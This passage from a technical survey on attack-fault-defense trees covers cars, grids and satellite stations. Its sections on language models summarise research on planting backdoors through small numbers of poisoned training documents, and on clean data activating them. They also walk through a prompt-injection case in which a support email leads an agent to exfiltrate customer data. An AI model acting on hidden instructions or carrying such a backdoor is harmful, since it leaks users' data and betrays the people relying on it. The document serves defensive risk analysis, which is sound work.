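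Fifty images also give only rough error rates. If SimBA's ease of use was 0.9, its attack probability of 0.56 means that it succeeded on 31 of the 50 images, and the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 0.48 to 0.74. A method that succeeds on none of the 50 could still have an error rate of almost 0.06.

### A branch for data poisoning

An evasion attack needs only the finished model. Poisoning begins before the model exists, and a branch for it in the car's tree needs at least three steps:

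1. **Access:** someone gets altered examples into the detector's training data.
2. **Survival:** the examples pass the manufacturer's screening, and training on them leaves a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger can activate. Later training does not remove it.
3. **Trigger:** the finished detector receives an image with the trigger, such as a pattern on a jacket, and misses the pedestrian.

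A sequential AND gate joins the steps, since each depends on the one before. Wearing the jacket in front of a car achieves nothing if the car's detector has no backdoor yet. Deleting the altered images after training does not remove the backdoor from the model.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew attack trees for a hospital assistant built on a language model. Their poisoning branch has three conditions under an ordinary AND gate: access to the training data or pipeline, a scheduled retraining, and weak filtering of the data. The retraining is also worth adding to the car's branch, because the attacker needs it but does not control it, just as the attacker in Kriaa's model of Stuxnet depends on an employee to plug in the infected USB stick.

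They rate the likelihood of tampering with the model, which includes poisoning, at 2 out of 5 if the attacker has to break into the infrastructure, and at 3 for an insider who is allowed to retrain the model. These ratings may be too low for models that learn from public data, because an attacker can poison that data without breaking in.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training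 data. The access step should therefore specify a number of examples instead of a percentage, and it does not become harder as the training set grows.

Clean text mixed in with the poison did not protect these models. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The speed depended on how Souly and colleagues had distributed the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

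A poisoned dataset can also be a shared leaf. If a manufacturer trains two redundant detectors on the same images, one set of poisoned examples can give both a backdoor, so the analyst should not treat the two backdoors as independent.

### When clean data activates the poison

One might expect that adding clean data can only weaken the poison or leave it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can also activate poison that does little by itself:

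| Effect of the trigger | Poison without added clean data | With added clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Language model answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Language model gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The first experiment is the closest to the case of a car's camera. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also had correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The patch made the classifier read new images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, and new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the rate for 5, 6, 8 and 9 to 60.5 percent, extending the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2 percent.

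In the German experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from "Michael". A second copy of the model, trained only on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered most questions from Michael in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without the clean ones produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

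The third experiment used examples of cheating on tasks, along with a trigger prompt that asked only for a passing grade.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so either could explain the unusual behavior, and training tends to link the behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

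L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants describe how strongly training resists change. It acts as if the data also contained *a* normal examples with only the task and *c* normal examples with only the trigger.

With their illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula oversimplifies by implying that poison alone never has much effect, since one of their models learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

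The effect occurs only under certain conditions. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0 percent, and so did removing the names from all the examples. One model also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues could not have seen the effect because their models always had plenty of clean text for contrast.

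Clean data is therefore not automatically a defense step in the tree. An attack may need it, and an ordinary training set will often supply it. A manufacturer that tests a supplier's images by training a trial model on them alone may find no backdoor, then create one by adding its own clean images. Analysts therefore have to estimate the probability of survival from tests on the complete training set. In these experiments, clean data could activate a backdoor when mixed with the poison, but weakened one when it came afterwards. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and a very simple image classifier, so the size of the effect in a pedestrian detector is unknown.

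The trigger step can also happen by accident. In the third experiment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger led to misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the untrained model. Similarly, a passerby's jacket might look enough like the attacker's pattern to act as the trigger. An OR gate at this step, with "attacker shows the trigger" and "similar pattern appears by chance" as inputs, adds a mixed cut set to the tree.

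Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that even the poisoning could happen by accident when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of these specialized models has an unintended flaw, its outputs could act as the poison and its subject area as the trigger. The branch would then contain only basic failures.

### Attack trees for language-model agents

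A language-model agent can take actions such as running commands, sending emails and changing databases. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it will read.

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their example, a developer uses it to help run a booking website, and a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. The attack has two objectives, to manipulate the agent and to get the data out. Each way of achieving an objective is rated low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing controls. An objective gets the highest rating among its options, and the whole attack gets the lower of the two objectives' ratings. Combining the attack's rating with its impact gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

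The data theft scores 9. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access leaves the score at 9, because the email and chat tools work outside the container. Restricting who the agent can email and removing suspicious links from its replies lower the score to 3. The manipulation is still rated high, since the agent's job includes reading customers' emails.

Accidental failures appear in a separate tree. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too. This failure scores 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. The method uses the highest impact from any cause, but Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of accidental corruption as only moderate, which would lower the 6 to 4.

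The accident and a deliberate attack on the same records would fit into one attack-fault tree. If M is a successful manipulation, H an error by the agent, and W the ability to change the database, the structure function is f = (M ∨ H) ∧ W. Removing W therefore protects against both causes.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), adds defenses and new scores to the trees for the hospital assistant. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For each attack step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar published flaw and use its rating for how easy it is to exploit. An OR gate takes the highest rating, and AND and sequential AND gates take the lowest. The paper adds the impact only at the top of the tree.

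Of the 15 main branches, 13 get the same final score, 7.5. Model tampering and prompt injection both score 7.5, although the other paper rates tampering at 2 to 3 out of 5 and prompt injection at 4. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that the scores are mainly for comparing defenses, and that the trees still show where the branches differ. For prompt injection, hardening every entry point lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.3, and using only prompt guardrails lowers it to 5.9.

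One of their rules has the same fault as the weighted average in the evasion tree. They treat the final step of an attack as complex unless most of the ways to prepare for it are simple. If there is one simple way, a typical attack scores 7.5. Adding a second, complex way creates a tie, so the final step counts as complex and the score falls to 5.9. The rule makes the system look safer when the attacker has more options, although they call this treatment of ties conservative.

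These trees include few accidental failures. One node, "task mismanagement", covers bugs and logic flaws as well as deliberate manipulation, but has no failure probability.

Neither group's trees include a hardware fault that makes an attack easier. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested whether faults can have this effect by flipping two random bits in one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. On average, the faults made almost no difference to prompt injection. In one model, it succeeded 32.7 percent of the time without faults and 32.5 percent with them. But when they repeated the whole test using one fault that had let an injection through, the success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent. The agent did its normal work as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

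If a fraction *f* of agents have this fault, prompt injection succeeds with probability 0.31 + 0.12 × *f*. For *f* = 0.001, the fault adds about 0.0001, which an analyst can ignore. An attacker who can deliberately cause the fault makes *f* equal to 1 for the chosen target, which raises the probability to 0.43.

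## Defenses in the tree and their effects on safety

An attack-defense tree represents a defense only as an obstacle to an attacker, but in a real car a defense can also break down or cause an accident. For example, a program that looks for altered camera images may raise a false alarm and make the car brake hard in fast traffic. A tree that covers all of this needs to combine attack steps, basic failures and defense steps.

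*Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) introduced the attack-fault-defense tree (AFDT), which models attacks, faults and defenses together. It has AND, OR, voting and inhibition gates. The blocking input of an inhibition gate can come from another inhibition gate, so a failure or an attack can disable a defense.

### How defenses change the cut sets

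Soltani and colleagues illustrate the model with a small system that can fail in two ways. Either failure C1 and attack step A1 both occur, or at least two of A1, A2 and C2 occur. Defense D1 blocks the first way and D2 blocks the second, but D1 stops working if a further failure, C3, occurs. The structure function is

f = (C1 ∧ A1 ∧ ¬(D1 ∧ ¬C3)) ∨ (at least two of A1, A2, C2 ∧ ¬D2).

Each choice of defenses has its own list of minimal cut sets:

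| No defense | D1 only | D2 only | D1 and D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C1, A1} | {C1, A1, C3} | {C1, A1} | {C1, A1, C3} |
| {A1, A2} | {A1, A2} | – | – |
| {A1, C2} | {A1, C2} | – | – |
| {A2, C2} | {A2, C2} | – | – |

D2 removes three cut sets. D1 removes none, but it adds a member to one cut set, because an attacker now also needs D1 to be broken. Suppose D2 is on, and C1 and C3 each have an invented probability of 0.01. An attacker who performs only A1 then succeeds with probability 0.01 if D1 is off and 0.0001 if D1 is on.

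In the paper's text, C3 disables D2, which contradicts the paper's table. If C3 did disable D2, switching on both defenses would leave three cut sets, {A1, A2, C3}, {A1, C2, C3} and {A2, C2, C3}, instead of one. This mistake is easy to make in a drawing, which is a reason to recompute the cut sets from the formula.

With n defenses there are 2ⁿ lists, so ten defenses already give 1,024.

### A power grid and a satellite ground station

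The 2026 study by Soltani and colleagues applies the model to GridShield, the system that reduces the power of car chargers when the local grid is overloaded. The tree has two defense steps. One is a sanity check on the sensor readings that the existing load-management software uses, and the other is GridShield itself. With four receivers, of which three must fail before GridShield stops working properly, the numbers of minimal cut sets are:

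| Active defenses | One member | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanity check | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GridShield | 5 | 0 | 32 | 76 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 32 | 76 |

GridShield increases the number of cut sets from 12 to 113, but 108 of these need three or four events at once. The other five deserve more attention because each is a single point of failure. Four of them are new, because they are ways for GridShield itself to fail. With both defenses on, three single points of failure remain, all from GridShield: a software bug, a human error and an insider attack. The experts' ratings imply that the insider attack takes little effort and needs no accidental failure.

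The paper is inconsistent about how serious this is. According to its discussion, an insider could overload the grid only if the load-management software malfunctioned at the same time. If so, the insider attack is not a cut set by itself, and the tree overstates the risk.

The insider attack exists only because GridShield's designers wanted to update the system remotely. A version without an internet connection would remove the attack from the tree, but someone would have to visit every charger to install an update. The team chose remote access with extra controls and monitoring. The bug and the human error were present in both designs, so the team prioritized measures such as reviewing the sender's code.

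*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) studies a cloud service from the Argentine company Ascentio that lets satellite operators rent a ground station. The top event is that commands to the satellite or data from it do not get through correctly. The paper lists 22 cut sets and any defenses that work against each. Six have no effective defense, and five of those consist of a single event, such as human error, malware or an insider attack.

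Segmentation removes ten of the 22 cut sets. These ten are all the possible pairs of five attack steps, which a single 2/5 voting gate could represent, so segmentation closes only one route into the system. Multi-factor authentication counters another set, which combines a stolen password, a username and a human error. But human error also appears as a cut set by itself. Unless the two entries refer to different errors, the larger set is not minimal, and authentication cannot prevent the top event once that error has occurred.

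In a tree of this size, an analyst may want to ask a specific question instead of reading every list. Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) designed a language for such questions in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*. An analyst can set any leaf to on or off and then ask, for instance, whether GridShield always prevents a physical overload, or which minimal scenarios include an attack on a sensor while both defenses are off. Soltani and colleagues leave tools for the language to later work.

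### What a defense budget buys

Cut sets show which defenses work, but not which to buy first. For attack-defense trees, Copae and colleagues compute the Pareto front between the defender's spending and the attacker's cost. The defender moves first, then the attacker sees which defenses are on and picks the cheapest attack that still succeeds.

Their small example has two attacks, either of which is enough. Attack a1 costs 5, and defense d1 stops it for 4. Attack a2 costs 10, and defense d2 stops it for 8. The method works upward with pairs (defender's cost, attacker's cost):

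1. The first attack and its defense give (0, 5) if the defender does nothing and (4, ∞) if d1 is on, where ∞ means that no attack works.
2. The second attack and its defense give (0, 10) and (8, ∞).
3. At the OR gate, the program combines each pair from step 1 with each from step 2. It adds the defender's costs and takes the smaller of the attacker's costs, which gives (0, 5), (8, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞).
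4. It discards (8, 5), because the defender can get the same result for nothing.

A defender with a budget of 8 should therefore buy d1 and keep the other 4. Spending all 8 on d2 would leave the cheaper attack open.

At the attacker's AND gates, the program adds the attacker's costs as well. The rules for the attacker are reversed at the defender's gates, because an attacker can defeat a defense that needs two parts by defeating the cheaper one, but has to defeat both if either part is enough for the defense to work.

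As in other trees, this procedure fails when nodes are shared. Copae and colleagues handle these cases with a binary decision diagram that tests all the defenses before any attack step, because the defender moves first. At an attack step, the method keeps whichever is cheaper, performing the step or skipping it. At a defense step, it combines the options from both branches, adds the cost of the defense to the options that use it, and removes every option that another beats.

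In one case study, a thief can take money at a cash machine or through online banking. Phishing can reveal both the username and the password, so it appears under two gates in the tree.

| Defender's budget | Attacker's cost if phishing counts twice | Correct attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 |

Text-message authentication is a better first purchase than the keypad cover suggested in the middle column. It costs 20 and forces the thief back to the cash machine. The cover costs 30 and would be a waste of money, because the thief can still phish the victim once and make a transfer for 80. An earlier analysis of the same tree gave only 140, the cost when the defender has unlimited money.

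The front can double in size with each added defense, but here it had only three points. On random trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the simple procedure took about a millisecond, while the decision-diagram method took about 1,000 seconds.

In this model, defenses always work unless an attacker disables them, and they do no harm. Tan and colleagues come closer to modeling harm from defenses. In their game on attack graphs, a control strict enough to delay attackers also hinders legitimate users, though hindering users is different from causing an accident. Copae and colleagues suggest building on AFDTs to add random failures to their method.

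### What machine-learning defenses cost

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at recognizing ordinary images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks rely partly on features that are useful in ordinary images but change under small alterations. A network that learns to ignore these features loses some useful information. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that all the adversarial training schemes it reviewed for object detection lowered accuracy.

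*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) measured this tradeoff for programs that locate a vehicle by finding the most similar picture in a database. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range made two current models wrong at least 99.8 percent of the time. Kira and colleagues decided in advance that a defense could lower ordinary accuracy on their validation images by at most five percentage points. Plain adversarial training never produced a usable model within this limit. Their method also keeps the network's output for an altered image close to the original network's output for the unaltered one. Within the limit, it raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47 percent for one model and 55 percent for the other.

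The drop in accuracy was much larger, up to 24 points, on two benchmarks whose conditions differed strongly from the training data. A car maker that measures the drop on familiar roads may therefore assign the leaf for ordinary mistakes an error rate that is far too low.

Changing the training objective can shift the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness without removing it. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, tested an objective meant to balance the two. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly and robustness fell on every dataset.

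Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. As an invented example, suppose adversarial training raises a pedestrian detector's miss rate from 0.5 to 1 percent for ordinary pedestrians and lowers it from 60 to 30 percent for pedestrians disguised by an attacker. Total misses fall only if more than about 1.6 percent of pedestrians are disguised. This calculation leaves out the possibility, seen in Yamaguchi and Aoki's evasion tree, that adversarial training makes some attacks easier.

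An input detector tries to recognize attacks without changing the network, but it can raise false alarms. *AD²* (2026) tested detectors in simulated driving with three kinds of attack on the cameras. In its data, the attack that blurs the image was visibly separate from clean images, but the other two overlapped with them. When attacked and clean images overlap on the quantity a detector measures, a threshold low enough to catch the attacks also flags some clean images.

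Filters are meant to repair the image instead of rejecting it. A filter has to finish before the network can start, so the evaluation of *PatchBlock* (2026), a filter against adversarial patches, covers accuracy as well as running time on three computers. If a filter takes a tenth of a second, a car moving at 50 kilometers per hour travels another 1.4 meters before it can react.

Some defenses greatly reduce the effect of attacks without eliminating it. *AdROD* (2026), a defense for the object detectors of automated cars, reduced the success rate of attacks to about 0.09 in tests on Faster R-CNN, with a modest loss of accuracy. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), poisoned training images reduced a sign classifier's accuracy from 99.90 to 10.6 percent. A defense based on nonlinear transformations raised it to 96.05 percent, which still left an error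 rate about 40 times what it was before the attack.

A fallback mode determines what the car does after an alarm. It might slow down, hand over to the driver or ignore the camera and rely on radar. Each option can fail in its own way. In the small tree for the braking car, the hazard occurs only if both sensors fail, as in the cut set {B, C}. If the car ignores its camera after an alarm, a false alarm has the same effect as a camera failure, and {false alarm, C} becomes a new cut set. A false alarm also helps an attacker who is jamming the radar.

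### When a defense both helps and harms

Trees with such side effects need more careful analysis than ordinary attack-defense trees. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that ordinary ones are monotone, in the sense that attack steps can only help the attacker and defense steps can only hinder the attacker. An analyst can therefore replace each leaf "the defense is on" with "the defense is off" and get a plain attack tree, which existing algorithms can analyze. The proof depends on keeping the two players' actions separate.

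A detector with false alarms breaks this rule. Let the leaves be:

- G: the defender switches the detector on.
- X: someone attacks the camera in a way that would work without a detector.
- M: the detector fails to stop the attack.
- F: the detector raises a false alarm.
- H: the car's reaction to the false alarm causes a hazard.

The structure function is

f = (X ∧ ¬(G ∧ ¬M)) ∨ (G ∧ F ∧ H).

G blocks an attack in the first bracket and makes a failure possible in the second. Replacing "on" with "off" does not help, because the new leaf would have the same two roles.

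The simplest solution is to compute the minimal cut sets separately for each choice of G. The only minimal cut set is {X} when the detector is off, and there are two, {X, M} and {F, H}, when it is on. A single list for both cases would be misleading, since {F, H} is harmless when the detector is off. Adversarial training fits the same pattern. The tree has one leaf for the original network's ordinary errors and another for the retrained network's, and the defense step determines which leaf counts.

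A single list for all cases has to include the state of the defense. Fault tree analysts call its entries prime implicants, which are the smallest combinations of events that have happened and events that have not. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews explain them with a crossroads in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*. Car A is approaching a red light with car B behind it, while car C has a green light. If A fails to stop, it hits C. If A stops and B does not, B hits A.

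The tree directly shows two combinations that lead to an accident: A fails to stop and C drives on, or A stops and B fails to stop. It does not show a third, where B fails to stop and C drives on, causing an accident whatever A does. The detector has a similar hidden combination, {X, F, H}, which causes the hazard whether the detector is on or off.

Even when G is fixed, a failure can make attacks more likely to succeed and false alarms less likely. For example, a detector that loses power stops no attacks but also raises no false alarms. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews mention a common approximation, which leaves out the conditions that require a part to be working because parts nearly always are. This is reasonable for the detector's power supply but not for G, which the defender chooses.

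### A detector that makes the car less safe

The following numbers are invented. Someone attacks one trip in 100,000, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 without the detector and 0.1 with it. The detector raises a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, and 1 percent of false alarms cause a hazard. Without the detector, the probability of a hazard per trip is

0.00001 × 0.6 = 6 per million.

With the detector, it is approximately

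0.00001 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 + 10 = 11 per million.

The detector reduces successful attacks from six to one but nearly doubles the total, because it raises 100 false alarms for every attack. An attack-defense tree would include only the reduction in successful attacks.

If *a* is the share of trips that someone attacks, the detector reduces the total only when

*a* × (0.6 − 0.1) > 0.001 × 0.01,

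which means more than two attacks per 100,000 trips.

| Attacks per 100,000 trips | Hazards per million trips, detector off | Hazards per million trips, detector on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 |

One false alarm per 1,000 trips is already a demanding requirement. At 20 images per second, the recording rate in the *AD²* tests, a half-hour trip produces 36,000 images. A detector that judged each image independently could wrongly flag only about one image in 36 million to meet the requirement. A false alarm rate of 1 percent per image, which might look good in a laboratory, would mean 360 false alarms per trip. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would help, but less than it would if errors were independent, because successive images are so similar.

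Improving the fallback mode may be easier than improving the detector. If the car slows gently after an alarm instead of braking hard, and only 0.1 percent of false alarms then cause a hazard, the total falls to 2 per million. This assumes that slowing gently stops as many attacks as braking hard.

An attacker might also trigger the alarm deliberately, for example with a pattern that resembles an attack. The analyst then needs an OR gate that joins this attack step to F. If someone does this on one trip in 100,000 and picks moments when half of all alarms cause a hazard, it adds another 5 hazards per million trips that would not occur in a car without a detector.

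The totals also weight all hazards equally. At one attack per 100,000 trips, the detector prevents 5 missed pedestrians per million trips and causes 10 hazards from false alarms, such as cars hit from behind. If a missed pedestrian is more than twice as bad as a hazard caused by a false alarm, the detector is worth having even at this attack rate. With separate top events for the two kinds of harm, the manufacturer could make that judgment openly.

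## Sensor spoofing and sensor failure in automated driving

The braking car's tree has so far included only two sensors and no brake failures. Many automated cars also have LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Their software also has more stages, including fusion, which combines what the sensors detect, and tracking, which follows each object over time. A fault or an attack at any point from the sensors to the brakes can cause the hazard.

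### A tree for the whole braking system

Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 40 meters ahead of a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour. Braking hard (at 7 meters per second squared), the car stops in about 14 meters, so it must start braking within 26 meters, or 1.9 seconds. The top event is "the vehicle does not brake for the pedestrian in time". Each of the three sensors detects objects separately, and the fusion software reports a pedestrian if any of them does.

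| Leaf | Event | Kind | Probability per pedestrian | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, L1, R1 | Camera, LiDAR or radar works but misses the pedestrian for 1.9 seconds | failure | 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 | illustrative |
| C2, L2, R2 | Camera, LiDAR or radar breaks | failure | 10⁻⁵ each | illustrative |
| C3 | Someone blinds the camera with a strong light | attack | 1 if tried | illustrative |
| L3 | Someone sends laser pulses that hide the pedestrian from the LiDAR | attack | 1 if tried | illustrative |
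| R3 | Someone jams the radar | attack | 1 if tried | illustrative |
| X | An altered object hides the pedestrian from both camera and LiDAR | attack | 0.6 if tried | measured |
| F | Fusion software discards a correct detection | failure | 10⁻⁷ | illustrative |
| M | Detections stop briefly, then return | failure | 0.01 | illustrative |
| K | Someone makes the software briefly mistake the pedestrian for another kind of object | attack | 1 if tried | illustrative |
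| G | Tracking software loses the pedestrian after a brief error and does not recover in time | failure | 10⁻⁴ | illustrative |
| P | Power supply to all sensors fails | failure | 10⁻⁷ | illustrative |
| B1 | Brakes or their control software fail | failure | 10⁻⁷ | illustrative |
| B2 | Someone blocks the brake command on the car's internal network | attack | 1 if tried | illustrative |

The 0.6 for X comes from the *Agent-OBJ* tests of one altered object against both a camera detector and a fusion model. This value is a rough fit because a fusion model differs from a separate LiDAR detector.

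The structure function is

f = P ∨ F ∨ B1 ∨ B2 ∨ ((M ∨ K) ∧ G) ∨ (C ∧ L ∧ R),

where C = C1 ∨ C2 ∨ C3 ∨ X, L = L1 ∨ L2 ∨ L3 ∨ X, and R = R1 ∨ R2 ∨ R3. It has 36 minimal cut sets:

| Kind | Minimal cut sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | {P}, {F}, {B1}, {M, G}, and the eight sets with one of C1 or C2, one of L1 or L2, and one of R1 or R2 | 12 |
| Attack | {B2}, {X, R3}, {C3, L3, R3} | 3 |
| Mixed | {K, G}, {X, R1}, {X, R2}, and the other 18 sets with one numbered leaf per sensor, such as {C3, L1, R1} | 21 |

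Without attacks, the car fails to brake for about 6 pedestrians in a million. Five of these six failures come from {C1, L1, R1}, if the three sensors miss independently, which is doubtful in heavy rain. Blinding the camera raises the probability of failing to brake to 0.001, and the altered object raises it to 0.06. An attacker who uses the altered object and also jams the radar succeeds with probability 0.6. An attacker who can block the brake command does not need to fool any sensor.

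### Published joint analyses

The closest published analysis concerns automatic emergency braking on an experimental car with a camera and LiDAR. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, combined the car industry's safety standard for faults with its cybersecurity standard. They drew what they call loss scenario trees, which have four layers:

1. The root is an unsafe control action, such as braking when there is no need.
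2. Below it are the components that could cause the action, such as the LiDAR.
3. Each component has the six STRIDE threat categories and a seventh for accidental failure.
4. The bottom layer gives the steps of each attack or fault, joined by AND and OR gates.

Li and colleagues list failure to brake as one of the unsafe actions, but the tree they work through covers the opposite hazard, braking when the obstacle is still farther away than the safe distance. The tree includes two attacks on the LiDAR and two on the brake control module. In one of the attacks on the brake control module, the attacker connects a phone to the car's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, takes over the car's communication unit, studies the unit's software and sends forged brake commands.

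Li and colleagues score each attack on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The totals for the four attacks range from 14 to 18, which the cybersecurity standard rates as medium feasibility. They combine this rating with the severity of the harm and how hard it is for the driver to prevent. Both components reach risk level 6, which they map to ASIL C, the second-highest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262, and to security level 4 out of 5.

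A shared scale makes it easier for safety and security teams to compare results, but also makes the safety level depend on the attacker's tools. ISO 26262 uses exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Li and colleagues replace this with attack feasibility. If attackers could spoof the LiDAR with standard instead of specialized equipment, the total for that attack would fall from 14 to 10. The risk level would then rise to 7 and the safety level to ASIL D, although the car and its rate of accidental failure would be the same. The example has no separate rating for accidental failures.

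The study also identifies six conflicts between safety and security requirements. For example, authenticating every message between the car's control units protects against forged commands but adds delay, which is dangerous in a braking system.

Attack-fault trees have rarely been applied directly to driving functions, and the existing examples are small. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-Analysis using Component Attack Fault Trees*, a 2026 conference paper by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, models headlamps that go out during night driving. The light can fail because of a faulty switch, a lost signal from a control unit, or missing information from the camera that watches for oncoming cars. An attacker can also send a false "off" signal through the car's diagnostic port. The tree has no probabilities and does not include the camera sending wrong information.

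*Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) covers part of the problem by combining attacks and defenses for connected cars in one tree. According to *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles*, most methods still treat faults, functional insufficiencies and cyberattacks separately.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

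Research on sensor attacks can be used to check whether a tree has left out conditions that an attack needs. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defenses for cars, ground robots and drones. They drew the attacks as System Error Propagation Graphs, in which each node is an attack, an error in part of the system, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes can carry a condition that must hold for the error to spread.

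Nodes also have attributes. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably the error lasts from one image to the next, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. Other attributes are whether the target is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how close to the car the error appears.

An attacker can use laser pulses to hide an object from a car's LiDAR. If the sensor fusion relies mainly on the LiDAR, the fused result misses the object too. If this error persists and the object is close, the car plans a path through it and collides. In an attack-fault tree, each of these conditions would be an input to an AND gate, alongside the attack step.

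The graph has no probabilities and starts from attacks rather than accidental failures, so it cannot replace the tree. In a pilot study, 15 security experts checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects. The lowest rating, 53 percent, was for the treatment of uncertainty. The study tested whether the graphs match the papers, which is easier to establish than whether the attacks would work on a road.

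### What fusion changes at the AND gate

The condition "the LiDAR dominates the fusion" does not appear in the tree above, because there any sensor can report a pedestrian by itself. A different fusion rule needs a different gate. Using the same numbers, and counting only misses by the sensors, the results are:

| Fusion rule | Gate for a miss | Miss, no attack | Miss, camera blinded | Miss, altered object X | Sensors an attacker must fool to create a false pedestrian |
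|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor is enough | AND | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.06 | any one |
| Two of three must agree | 2/3 voting | 0.0015 | 0.11 | 0.60 | any two |
| The camera decides | none | 0.005 | 1 | 0.60 | the camera |

If the fusion rule reports a pedestrian whenever any sensor detects one, attacks or faults must affect every sensor to hide a real pedestrian, but only one sensor to create a false one. The tree for a missed pedestrian therefore has an AND gate where the tree for unwanted braking, the hazard in Li and colleagues' example, has an OR gate. An analyst who chooses a fusion rule by looking at only one of these trees may make the other hazard much worse.

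There is too little evidence to say how often an attack on one sensor survives fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with fusion. The success rates from the other 55 therefore belong on leaves below the fusion gate, such as C3 and L3, and do not give the probability that the car as a whole misses a pedestrian.

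Some attacks on a single sensor can defeat sensor fusion. Hallyburton and colleagues altered only LiDAR data, but they chose the altered region so that the data stayed consistent with the camera image and dominated the fusion. An attacker who can do this needs to compromise only one sensor, whereas the AND gate would require all three.

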